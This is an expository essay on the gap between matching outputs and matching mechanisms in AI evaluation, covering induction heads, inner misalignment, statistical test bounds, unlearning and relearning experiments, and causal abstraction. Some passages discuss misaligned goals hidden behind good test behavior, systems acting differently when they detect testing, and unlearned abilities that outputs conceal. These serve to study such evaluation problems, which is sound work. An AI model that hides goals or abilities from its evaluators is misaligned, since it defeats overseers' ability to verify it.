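# Extensional and mechanistic agreement in alignment evaluation

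## Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Two systems agree extensionally if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and mechanistically if they produce those outputs in the same way. Two sorting programs that return the same list by different steps agree extensionally but not mechanistically. The difference matters for AI evaluation because most tests record only what a system does, but people often use the results to draw conclusions about how it works or what it will do in untested conditions.

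Insertion sort and merge sort both turn the list 5, 2, 4, 1 into 1, 2, 4, 5, but they use different steps. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in order among those it has already handled, so the list becomes 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 1, then 1, 2, 4, 5. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves into 2, 5 and 1, 4, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. A short proof shows that the two programs return the same result for every finite list of numbers, so someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which one is running.

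Someone who can look inside the two programs can tell them apart at once. On 1,000 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 10,000. An intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state to see how later states and outputs respond, also distinguishes them. If we stop each program just before its last stage and swap the first two numbers in its half-finished list, insertion sort returns 1, 4, 2, 5, and merge sort returns 1, 4, 5, 2.

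Systems f and g agree extensionally on a set of inputs D when f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. The strength of the claim depends on D, since two sorting programs agreeing on the dozen lists that someone happened to try is much weaker than their agreeing on all lists. Two systems agree mechanistically, at a given level of detail, when they produce their outputs by the same internal steps. Insertion sort written in Python and insertion sort written in C make the same comparisons in the same order, but the processor executes different instructions. Choosing the right level is hard for anything more complicated than a sorting program.

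Two systems that share every step that affects the output must also produce the same output. So if they give different outputs on the same input, their mechanisms differ somewhere. The sorting programs show, however, that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms.

### Older forms of the distinction

Logicians distinguished matching outputs from matching mechanisms long before anyone evaluated AI systems. In set theory, a function is a set of pairs, each joining an argument to a value, and two functions are equal exactly when they contain the same pairs. This is called extensional equality. The lambda calculus, a notation for computation that Alonzo Church invented around 1930, instead treats a function as a rule for getting from the argument to the value, which logicians call an intensional conception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the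 example of x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1, which are the same set of pairs but plausibly different rules.

The same entry warns that philosophers of language use "intensional" differently, to mean agreement in every possible world. "The highest mountain on earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas" both refer to Everest, but they would refer to different mountains if a peak outside the Himalayas were taller than Everest. On the usual view, arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 agree intensionally in this sense even though the rules differ. The word "mechanistic" avoids the ambiguity.

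The vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information, and used a cash register to explain them. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A register adds because addition fits how people expect a bill to behave. The order of the goods should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal numerals and the schoolbook method of adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's circuits. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so two systems that agree at one level may differ at the next.

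The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar distinction for models of human thought. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model is weakly equivalent to a person when the two compute the same input–output function. It is strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider strong equivalence too demanding for comparing a brain with a computer, and they propose a coarser standard based on shared features of process, such as trial and revision. The two standards differ in how detailed the match must be, but both require more than matching outputs.

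A current example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But its predictions stop matching people's choices when experimenters slightly reword a task in a way that changes its meaning for people, and it often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the instructions or make them misleading. This evidence is itself behavioral, and it counts against a shared process because the experimenters widened the set of inputs until the outputs diverged.

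### Neural networks and the models around them

A programmer writes the steps of a sorting program, but nobody writes the steps a neural network follows. The network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly scores the network's outputs and adjusts the parameters to improve the score. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on narrower material. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The usual kinds of training score only outputs, so they put little direct pressure on a network to use one mechanism rather than another that scores equally well.

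A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute as they turn a particular input into an output. Unlike the parameters, they change from one input to the next. Anyone who has the parameters can record every activation and alter any of them, which makes a network much easier to study than a brain, though its activations are not easy to interpret.

Barez and colleagues define behavioral analysis as studying a model f through pairs (x, f(x)) for inputs x in a finite test set, and mechanistic analysis as examining the activations and parameters that produce the behavior. They point out that two models with identical input–output behavior may compute in very different ways, with one using features that generalize and the other using brittle shortcuts.

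Developers and researchers also train models to stand in for human judgment or for other models. A reward model learns to score outputs as people would, and developers use its scores to train or rank other models. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that researchers fit to a complex one and use to explain it. In both cases, a match in outputs is easy to measure but does not show that the reasons behind them match. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as honesty, from a model's activations rather than its outputs. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To learn whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to intervene on the model's internals.

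### Terms with two definitions

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In February 2023, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan argued that many of the field's terms have both a behavioral definition, based on properties visible from outside, and a mechanistic one, based on how things work inside. People who use the same word in different senses then misunderstand each other, or believe they know more than they do.

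One of Chan's examples is the induction head. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention head is a component of a transformer that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, with weights that set how much comes from each position. If token A is followed by B and later appears again, an induction head puts its weight on the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next.

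In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, described a mechanism for this in small transformers with two layers of attention and no other layers. A head in the first layer records at each position the token just before it. At the second A, a head in the second layer attends to the position whose record matches A, which holds B, and copies B to the output.

Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to study larger models and conceded that "induction head" had been used vaguely, for "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together". They settled on two scores that don't refer to how the head works, and measured both on random tokens repeated in the same order. The first score is the share of attention that goes from the second occurrence of a token A to B, the token that followed the first A. The second is how far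 the head's output raises B above the other candidates.

Chan often met people who confused these definitions and so overestimated how well anyone understood the mechanisms of large models. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Variengien (2023) explained why the scores don't establish a head's mechanism. Repeated random text offers almost nothing to predict from except the repetition, so a head that does something complicated on ordinary text may just copy on random text. Some heads that pass the test also match words in a sentence to their translations, allowing for different word order, which nobody could have deduced from the scores. The mechanistic account is also incomplete, because even in the two-layer models, the heads use more paths through the network than the two-head account includes, and it was unclear what the extra paths do.

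Later work supports Variengien. Saanum (2025) found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, behave differently from one another when the earlier text offers several candidates for B. Some favor the last candidate and others the first. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that induction heads in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, often match loosely rather than token for token. One of them, a poetry head, connects "gleam" to the line break after "dream" by sound, which an induction score that counts only identical tokens misses. The paper traced the head's main steps and found that it matches sounds but then copies in the same way as a literal induction head. A partial mechanistic account therefore exists for at least one such head in a commercial model, but it came from examining the head's internal computation.

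Chan's other example is inner misalignment. In reinforcement learning, developers train a policy, the network that chooses actions, with a reward function that scores what it does. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, offered several definitions, one of which is behavioral. Under this definition, developers train a policy until it earns high reward, then observe it in a different environment without further training. If it acts competently but undesirably and still earns high reward under the original function, the function was wrong and the failure is one of outer alignment. If it acts competently but undesirably and earns low reward, the failure is one of inner alignment. This test doesn't require examining the network's internals, but someone has to decide what counts as competent and apply the original reward function in a new setting.

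In Ngo's mechanistic definition of misalignment, a goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the policy's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. A policy is misaligned when the goals it has for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences. The misalignment is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it, and inner to the extent that how the policy tends to generalize would have made it hard to prevent.

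The two definitions can classify the same policy differently. A policy with a bad goal may behave well in the test environment because good behavior there serves the goal, so it counts as aligned under the behavioral definition. A policy with no represented goals may misbehave and count as an inner alignment failure under the behavioral definition, but under the mechanistic definition it is neither aligned nor misaligned. Ngo grants that the mechanistic definition is less precise but mostly uses it, because the behavioral one draws attention to the failures of existing systems and away from those of more goal-directed future systems. Chan also thinks the mechanistic definition matters more here.

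Chan does not take that view of every term. Behavioral definitions are far easier to check, and they can work even when people misunderstand the mechanism. People could recognize fire by its heat and glow when the best theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and they could still use that definition after the theory was abandoned. Sometimes the behavior itself is what matters. Whether an AI has seized power, for example, does not depend on which algorithm it runs.

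The case for mechanistic definitions is that a correct one predicts more. Someone who knows the two-head mechanism can predict how a head will respond to slightly different text, or to the removal of the first-layer head, and is less likely to group unlike things under one name. But mechanistic definitions can be wrong, as the phlogiston account of burning was, or incomplete. The two-head account leaves out part of what even the smallest models do. Chan recommends stating which kind of definition is in use and keeping to it.

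### From test results to predictions

The same confusion occurs in inferences as well as in definitions. The systems under comparison might be a model and a human expert, or an actual model and an imagined one that has exactly the goals its developers wanted. People then tend to treat four claims as one:

1. The two systems agree on the tests.
2. They agree on all inputs.
3. They work the same way.
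4. They will agree in new conditions.

Each step from a behavioral to a functional to a causal-mechanistic claim needs its own support, so *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, asks researchers to mark every headline claim as one of the three.

Generalizing from the tests to all inputs requires a reason to think that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. For the sorting programs, a proof provides that reason. There is usually no such proof for a language model, so evaluators have to infer properties from finite traces of interaction, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem.

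Even complete agreement in outputs would not establish that two systems work the same way. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two networks, one with four noisy units connected in loops and the other a chain in which signals travel only forward. At a fixed delay after the input, their outputs follow exactly the same probabilities, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. Yet the looped network has 0.28 bits of φ, a measure of how far a network operates as an integrated whole, while the chain has zero. The paper also proves that, for any chosen delay, every looped network has a forward-only counterpart with the same output probabilities at that delay.

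If two systems agreed on all inputs, an evaluator could often predict that they would agree on new ones without any claim about mechanism. Evaluators appeal to mechanism because they have only test results, and a shared mechanism would explain why the agreement should extend to untested inputs. But they then need evidence for the shared mechanism other than the agreement on the tests.

New conditions can also change things other than the inputs, such as the time allowed. Insertion sort and merge sort return the same output for every list, given enough time. But on a million numbers in random order, insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort fewer than 20 million, so with a one-second deadline, merge sort may return a sorted list while insertion sort returns nothing. Programs that share a mechanism can also disagree if the description of what they share omits a detail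 that matters under the new conditions. For example, two copies of insertion sort make the same comparisons in the same order on any list of small numbers, even if one stores numbers as signed 32-bit integers and the other has no size limit. If the list also includes three billion, the 32-bit copy may store it as a negative number and put it first.

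## How far agreement in outputs reaches

When people say that two systems behave the same way, they may mean that the systems agree on a set of tests, on average over some range of inputs, on every possible input, or even after both receive the same further training. A finite number of tests supports some of these claims far better than others.

### Four strengths of agreement

Anyone can check whether two systems agree on a finite test set by running both, but that agreement alone implies nothing about other inputs. For example, a table that stores an expert's answers to a thousand questions agrees with the expert on those questions but has no answer to any other.

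Average agreement depends on a distribution P, which gives the probability of each input. If d(f(x), g(x)) measures how far two outputs differ, the systems f and g agree on average to within ε when the expected value of d over inputs from P is at most ε. When d is 1 for different outputs and 0 for equal ones, this average is the rate of disagreement. The average can be low even if the systems disagree on every input of some rare kind. If that kind makes up one input in ten thousand and the systems agree on everything else, their disagreement rate is only 0.01%.

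Equal accuracy is an even weaker form of agreement. Two classifiers that are each right on 97% of images may be wrong about different images, and so disagree on as many as 6%. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The two networks in a pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 first and the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits. In 16 of the pairs, both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they still gave different answers on about 3% of images.

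Showing that two models agree on every possible input usually requires a proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens, so nobody can run two language models on all of them. Most known cases of exact agreement between neural networks were constructed, for example by reordering a network's units in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged.

Developers and users often fine-tune models after someone has evaluated them, so it matters whether models that agree will still agree after further training. This depends on more than their outputs, because training acts on the parameters. Suppose that f multiplies its input by a weight of 2, while g multiplies its input by a fixed 10 and then by a weight of 0.2. Both return 2x for every number x. Suppose each weight is then trained for one step on the input 1 with the target 3, using half the squared error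 as the loss and a step size of 0.01. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a weight in proportion to the error and to the number that the weight multiplies, which is 1 in f and 10 in g. The weight in f goes from 2 to 2.01, and the weight in g goes from 0.2 to 0.3. For the input 1, f now returns 2.01 and g returns 3.

If two systems agree after every possible course of further training, including none, they also agree on every input now. Agreement after one particular course is a much weaker claim, because enough training on the same data can make very different systems produce similar outputs.

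### What a clean run of tests supports

A test set supports a limited inference about average agreement. Let p be the probability that a random input from P produces a failure (a wrong answer, or a disagreement between two systems). The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n.

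After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. If the system then handles a million inputs from the same distribution, the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures. A system that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, yet would fail about 100 times on a million inputs. An evaluator needs about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

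The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the probability that a particular system's failure rate is below the bound. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If a developer tests 100 such versions and releases one that passes, about five will pass by chance, so the released version's clean record is little evidence that its failure rate is below the bound.

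The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 100 questions with 30 wordings each, and the system handles either all the wordings of a question or none. Then there are only 100 independent tests, the bound is about 3%, and a million uses could include 30,000 failures.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If 30 of the 3,000 test questions were in Korean, the bound for Korean questions alone is almost 10%, so a million Korean questions could produce about 95,000 failures. Similarly, the 32-bit copy of insertion sort could pass any number of tests on small numbers and still fail on larger ones. People who try to break a system pick unusual inputs on purpose, and the bound doesn't cover those inputs. If a system behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested, no number of tests gives a bound for its behavior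 in use.

### Whether equal behavior is enough

In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on model identity (not the one on misalignment research), Vacslav Glukhov argues that testing can refute the claim that two trained systems compute the same function but cannot establish it. A single disagreement refutes it, but two systems that agree on a data set of any size can still differ outside it. Glukhov bases this on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Someone could take one system's function, bend it between the tested points, and find a network that closely follows the bent version.

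The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Glukhov also says that conventional software differs from trained systems because a specification fixes its behavior and people can in principle test it fully. But this difference seems to depend more on proof than on testing, since tests alone can't show that two sorting programs always agree either.

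Glukhov considers the opposing view that if two systems give the same outputs to within acceptable tolerances, an engineer may treat them as the same and replace one with the other, whatever is inside. Glukhov grants that this is practical and fits how engineers work, but objects that nobody can verify the equivalence it relies on. Someone could modify a system so that it passes every test but does something harmful on one particular input, which is a serious concern where security matters or regulators need guarantees.

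This objection is strong against a claim about every input but weaker against a claim about averages. The practical view requires only agreement within tolerances, and 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below about one in 1,000 for ordinary inputs of the same kind. That may be enough for a system that sorts photographs, but it is not enough where one failure is a disaster or an adversary chooses the inputs. Glukhov recommends that evaluators state the region of inputs and the tolerances within which they count two models as the same, and otherwise claim only that a model is adequate for the task.

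Matching outputs don't make two systems interchangeable if anyone is going to train them further. In the example above, f and g match on every input but give different outputs after one training step. Better testing wouldn't remove this difficulty for the practical view, which treats two systems as interchangeable when their outputs match.

### Matching a model that never learned

The clearest experiment on how far agreement in outputs reaches comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model without training a new one. The usual standard of success is an oracle, a model trained without the unwanted material. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) described the aim as outputs statistically indistinguishable from the oracle's. Many earlier methods increased a model's error on the unwanted examples but had no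 target for deciding when to stop. Georgiev and colleagues proposed oracle matching, which trains the model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on a sample of inputs that includes the unwanted examples. They found that the agreement extended to inputs outside the sample.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that meets this standard has lost the unwanted ability. Their language and arithmetic experiments each began with a reference model that had both wanted and unwanted abilities. In the language experiment, the unwanted ability was Korean. The reference model had 100 million parameters and trained on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, while an oracle with the same architecture trained on one billion tokens of English. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had 300 million parameters and trained on English text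 mixed with arithmetic problems. The reference model's problems covered all four operations, but for the oracle, more English text replaced the multiplication and division problems.

Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the oracle, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. Both had the oracle's architecture, and they trained on the same data with the same settings. The training minimized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the oracle's next-token probabilities and the student's, which measures how much the two differ and is zero only when they are identical. The data included the Korean text or the multiplication and division problems, so the students also came to match the oracle on material it had not learned. For both students, the average divergence fell to nearly zero.

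Finally, they trained the oracle and both students on the unwanted material for 500 steps, measuring the unwanted ability every five steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights, and compared the models at each point using whichever rate had recovered the most ability by then. The student that started from the reference model relearned quickly in both domains, while the one that started from random weights relearned slowly, at close to the oracle's speed. The same pattern held at every learning rate.

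A model that relearns an ability slowly can still learn it. In *distillation robustifies unlearning*, an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors pointed out that even the oracle reached 50% in the arithmetic experiment under this retraining. The 500 steps were enough to teach much of the ability from scratch, so the evidence is the difference in how quickly the models learned.

The two students had the same targets and training, and ended with almost the same outputs. They differed only in their starting weights, so the difference in relearning must have come from there. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the paper's authors, says that the reference model's weights already encoded the ability, that matching the oracle only suppressed it, and that retraining merely had to reconnect it. This is plausible but goes beyond the experiment,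 which varied the starting weights as a whole and did not isolate what in them sped up relearning. The student that started from the reference model's weights might have kept an almost complete ability to write Korean, or only useful internal representations of Korean words.

The near-zero divergence was also an average over the training data, so the students may have differed from the oracle on rare inputs, or very slightly on many. The experiment therefore shows only that close average agreement can disappear with further training. The arithmetic of f and g supports the stronger claim that even agreement on every input can disappear.

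Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the role of the weights. They took a model in which an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed the unwanted ability, and damaged its weights θ by replacing them with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise and β sets its scale. They then trained the damaged model to match the outputs it gave before the damage. With β fixed at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 0.8, a larger α generally made the model relearn the unwanted ability more slowly. The model had to reproduce the same outputs each time, but a larger α kept less of the old weights.

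Training a student model to match a teacher on one set of inputs can also give it the teacher's ability on another set. In *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, one author described a preliminary experiment with simple stories, in which the teacher still had the unwanted ability. The student did well on the unwanted material without having seen any of it in training. The author attributed this to the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the text. For example, if a teacher has learned that a company has data centers in two cities, it gives both cities a high probability after "The company's data center is in", even if the text names only one. In a similar experiment with English and Korean, however, leaving out the Korean text did keep the student from learning Korean. The author expected the result to depend on how similar the contexts of the wanted and unwanted material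 are.

These models are tiny compared with current commercial ones, and the two unwanted abilities are broad and fairly easy to separate from the wanted ones. Half of the reference model's language training was in Korean. A handful of facts, or a tendency to deceive, might leave much more or much less behind in the weights. Lee and colleagues also damaged the weights of Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. This also slowed relearning, and it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about five points. But that experiment compared unlearning methods with one another and did not repeat the oracle matching, so it is still unknown whether the gap between the two students would grow or shrink in larger models.

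### Later evidence

Several studies from 2026 test the same idea independently, without repeating the experiment. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, removed one class of images from image classifiers, then retrained the classifiers on five examples of that class. They measured how many epochs, or passes through the retraining data, each classifier needed to recognize the class with 90% accuracy. Of ten classifiers that had never seen the class, seven reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. With an unlearning method called SSD, all three classifiers reached it in 25 to 35 epochs, and with one called POUR-D, two of three did so in 15 or 16. With a method called Amnesiac, none of the three did. Matching outputs therefore don't always hide an ability that is easy to recover. The outputs also matched much less closely than in Lee's experiment, since the classifiers were matched only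 on having near-zero accuracy on the removed class and high accuracy on the others. A finer comparison of outputs might have revealed some of the differences before any retraining.

There is similar evidence from language models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared versions of a model that two unlearning methods had brought to nearly identical accuracy on the unwanted material, with similar performance on ordinary text. After the same retraining, one version consistently recovered less than the other. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had learned German and then lost it while learning another language needed 14.3% fewer steps to relearn it than models that had never encountered German needed to learn it. Swapping the early layers between the two kinds of model shrank this gap the most, so much of the advantage lay in those layers. The effect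 is clear but modest, and the size of a hidden difference evidently varies a good deal.

Identical further training does not necessarily remove such differences either. Mutlu continued the shared training of five pairs of digit classifiers to 50,000 steps, and the two networks in a pair still disagreed on 2.9% of images. These were very small networks on an easy task, and the result doesn't show what would happen with longer training or other data.

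Some hidden differences appear without any retraining. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, applied unlearning methods, and compared the results with models that had received the same training without those facts. Many of the unlearned models matched the comparison models well on the phrasings used in training. This agreement did not extend to new phrasings of the same facts, where they assigned considerably higher probability to the correct answers than the comparison models did.

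Yang and Yeung also built a deliberately misleading model by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores of the answers it was supposed to have forgotten, just before the model turned those scores into probabilities. This model still contained the facts, but it passed all the output tests in 12 of 45 trials.

In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) proved a general result about agreement after further training, of which f and g are an example. They considered networks whose last layer multiplies a list of internal features by adjustable weights. When such a network takes one training step on an example, and only the last layer changes, its output for another input changes in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs' features, which is the sum of the products of corresponding features. If two networks agree on a set of inputs, they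 will still agree after a step on any one of them only if each of these inner products is the same in both networks. For the input 1, the inner product with itself is 1 in f and 100 in g. Multiplying the difference of 99 by the step size of 0.01 and the error of 1 gives 0.99, which is the gap between 2.01 and 3.

Dolgova and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image classifiers that had unlearned a fifth of their training data. They kept each classifier's features fixed and trained a new last layer to recognize 102 kinds of flower. Classifiers retrained without the deleted data reached 90.3% accuracy. Classifiers produced by eight unlearning methods, most of which did well on the standard output tests, ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. The output tests missed a loss of useful features here, whereas in Lee's experiment they missed a leftover ability. For one method, the researchers closed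 most of the gap by adding the features found only in the retrained classifiers. Adding random features did not have this effect.

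## When two systems share a mechanism

Whether two trained networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description of the mechanism includes. Almost no two networks match in every weight, but almost all networks that perform the same task match in rough outline. Useful standards lie between these extremes, and researchers disagree about where.

### Different weights, same computation

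Suppose a network takes one number x and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network multiplies each unit's result by another weight and adds the products. If the hidden weights are 1 and −1 and the output weights are 3 and 5, the network returns 3x for positive x and −5x for negative x. Swapping the two units gives hidden weights of −1 and 1 and output weights of 5 and 3. Every weight is different, but the network does the same arithmetic. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways, so a test that required identical weights would reject nearly every real match.

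Other changes preserve the function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used several of them to build networks with identical outputs. A ReLU network's output stays the same if a unit's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights divided by 10, if a unit is replaced with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight, or if a unit is added whose outgoing weights are all zero.

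Whether these changes matter depends on what the comparison is for. For example, the networks f and g in the previous section differ by a rescaling of this kind, which matters only to someone who plans to train them further.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a standard that ignores such differences. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and maps the network's internal states to the values of those variables. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the results correspond. If they do for every permitted change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

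For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Algorithm A first computes S = a + b and then returns S + c. Algorithm B first computes T = b + c and then returns a + T. The two algorithms give the same output for every input. The network has two hidden units, u = a + b and v = c, and returns u + v.

We can test which algorithm the network follows with two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7). On (4, 5, 7), S is 9. If we run algorithm A on (1, 2, 3) but set S to 9, it returns 12. The network also returns 12 if we run it on (1, 2, 3) but copy in u from its run on (4, 5, 7), so u behaves as S should.

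Algorithm B fails the same test. T is 12 on (4, 5, 7), so running B on (1, 2, 3) with T set to 12 returns 13. In the network, copying u gives 12, copying v gives 10, and copying both gives 16, none of which matches. A different mapping would not help, because a + b and c do not determine b + c.

An interchange intervention copies an internal state from one run of the network into another. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network then gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

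The general condition is τ(L under I) = H under ω(I), where L is the network, H is the algorithm and I is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate group of the network's units and leaves any remaining units unused.

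Real networks often spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore usually apply an invertible transformation to the hidden state and look for the variables among the new coordinates. To intervene, they replace a coordinate and convert the result back into ordinary activations. A method called distributed alignment search trains the transformation so that the network's outputs after these interventions match the algorithm's.

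The transformation makes the test easier to pass. Suppose another network has three hidden units that hold a, b and c, and an output that adds all three at once. We can rewrite its hidden state as (a + b, b, c). On the input (1, 2, 3), setting the first coordinate to 9 gives (9, 2, 3), which converts back to the activations (7, 2, 3). The network returns 12, as algorithm A predicts. If we instead rewrite the hidden state as (a, b, b + c), setting the last coordinate to 12 gives the activations (1, 2, 10), and the network returns 13, as algorithm B predicts. The network matches both algorithms, although none of its units holds either partial sum.

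### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied two algorithms that small transformers appeared to learn when trained to add numbers modulo 59. Modular addition works like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each network scores every possible answer c and outputs the one with the highest score.

In both algorithms, the network represents a number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. The score for c is then

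clock score = cos w(a + b − c),

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

so the line from the center of the circle through the midpoint lies at half the sum of the angles. The network then doubles this angle, which it can do without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The result is

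pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero. But it makes all the scores small when the two points are nearly opposite. With k = 1, the factor is 1 when a = b and about 0.03 when a and b differ by 29. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, which gives no direction. Networks compensate by using several frequencies at once, because points that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

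They used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is based on the score of the correct answer for every pair of inputs. It is the average standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its standard deviation among all pairs. It is zero if the score depends only on a − b, and close to one if a − b makes no difference. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network. A separate measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in the representations of a and b. The two responses were 99% similar in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

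Distance irrelevance uses only the networks' scores. The two networks agree extensionally if we count only the answer as output, but not if we also count the scores. So here, recording behavior in more detail, by including the scores, was enough to distinguish the networks without any intervention.

A good fit to one formula does not show that a network uses it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that each formula explains 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other, so a researcher who tested only the clock formula on a pizza network might think it fit well. When Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas on single circles of their pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula explained 75%.

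Even this mechanistic account was partly behavioral. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed a layer's outputs for all possible inputs to check that it doubles the angle. This shows what the layer computes but not how. Every mechanistic account eventually reaches parts that it describes only by their inputs and outputs.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each unit responds to possible answers that are close together on its circle, and units with different frequencies jointly single out the correct one. The paper compares the two versions to implementations of the same search algorithm, one using a linked list and the other a queue. The paper's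 claim is compatible with Zhong's account, because the two networks can share a mechanism at the more abstract level and differ at the more detailed one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur in ordinary training. They found that in both kinds of network, the units that receive the attention layer's output have a pre-ReLU input close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are constant phases. They proved that if the two phases are equal in every unit of a given frequency, those units together contain only the information in the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were usually close to equal in both the supposed pizzas and the supposed clocks. In a network that Zhong and colleagues released as an example of a clock, two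 dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance among the units of one frequency, and the points plotted in those dimensions formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts.

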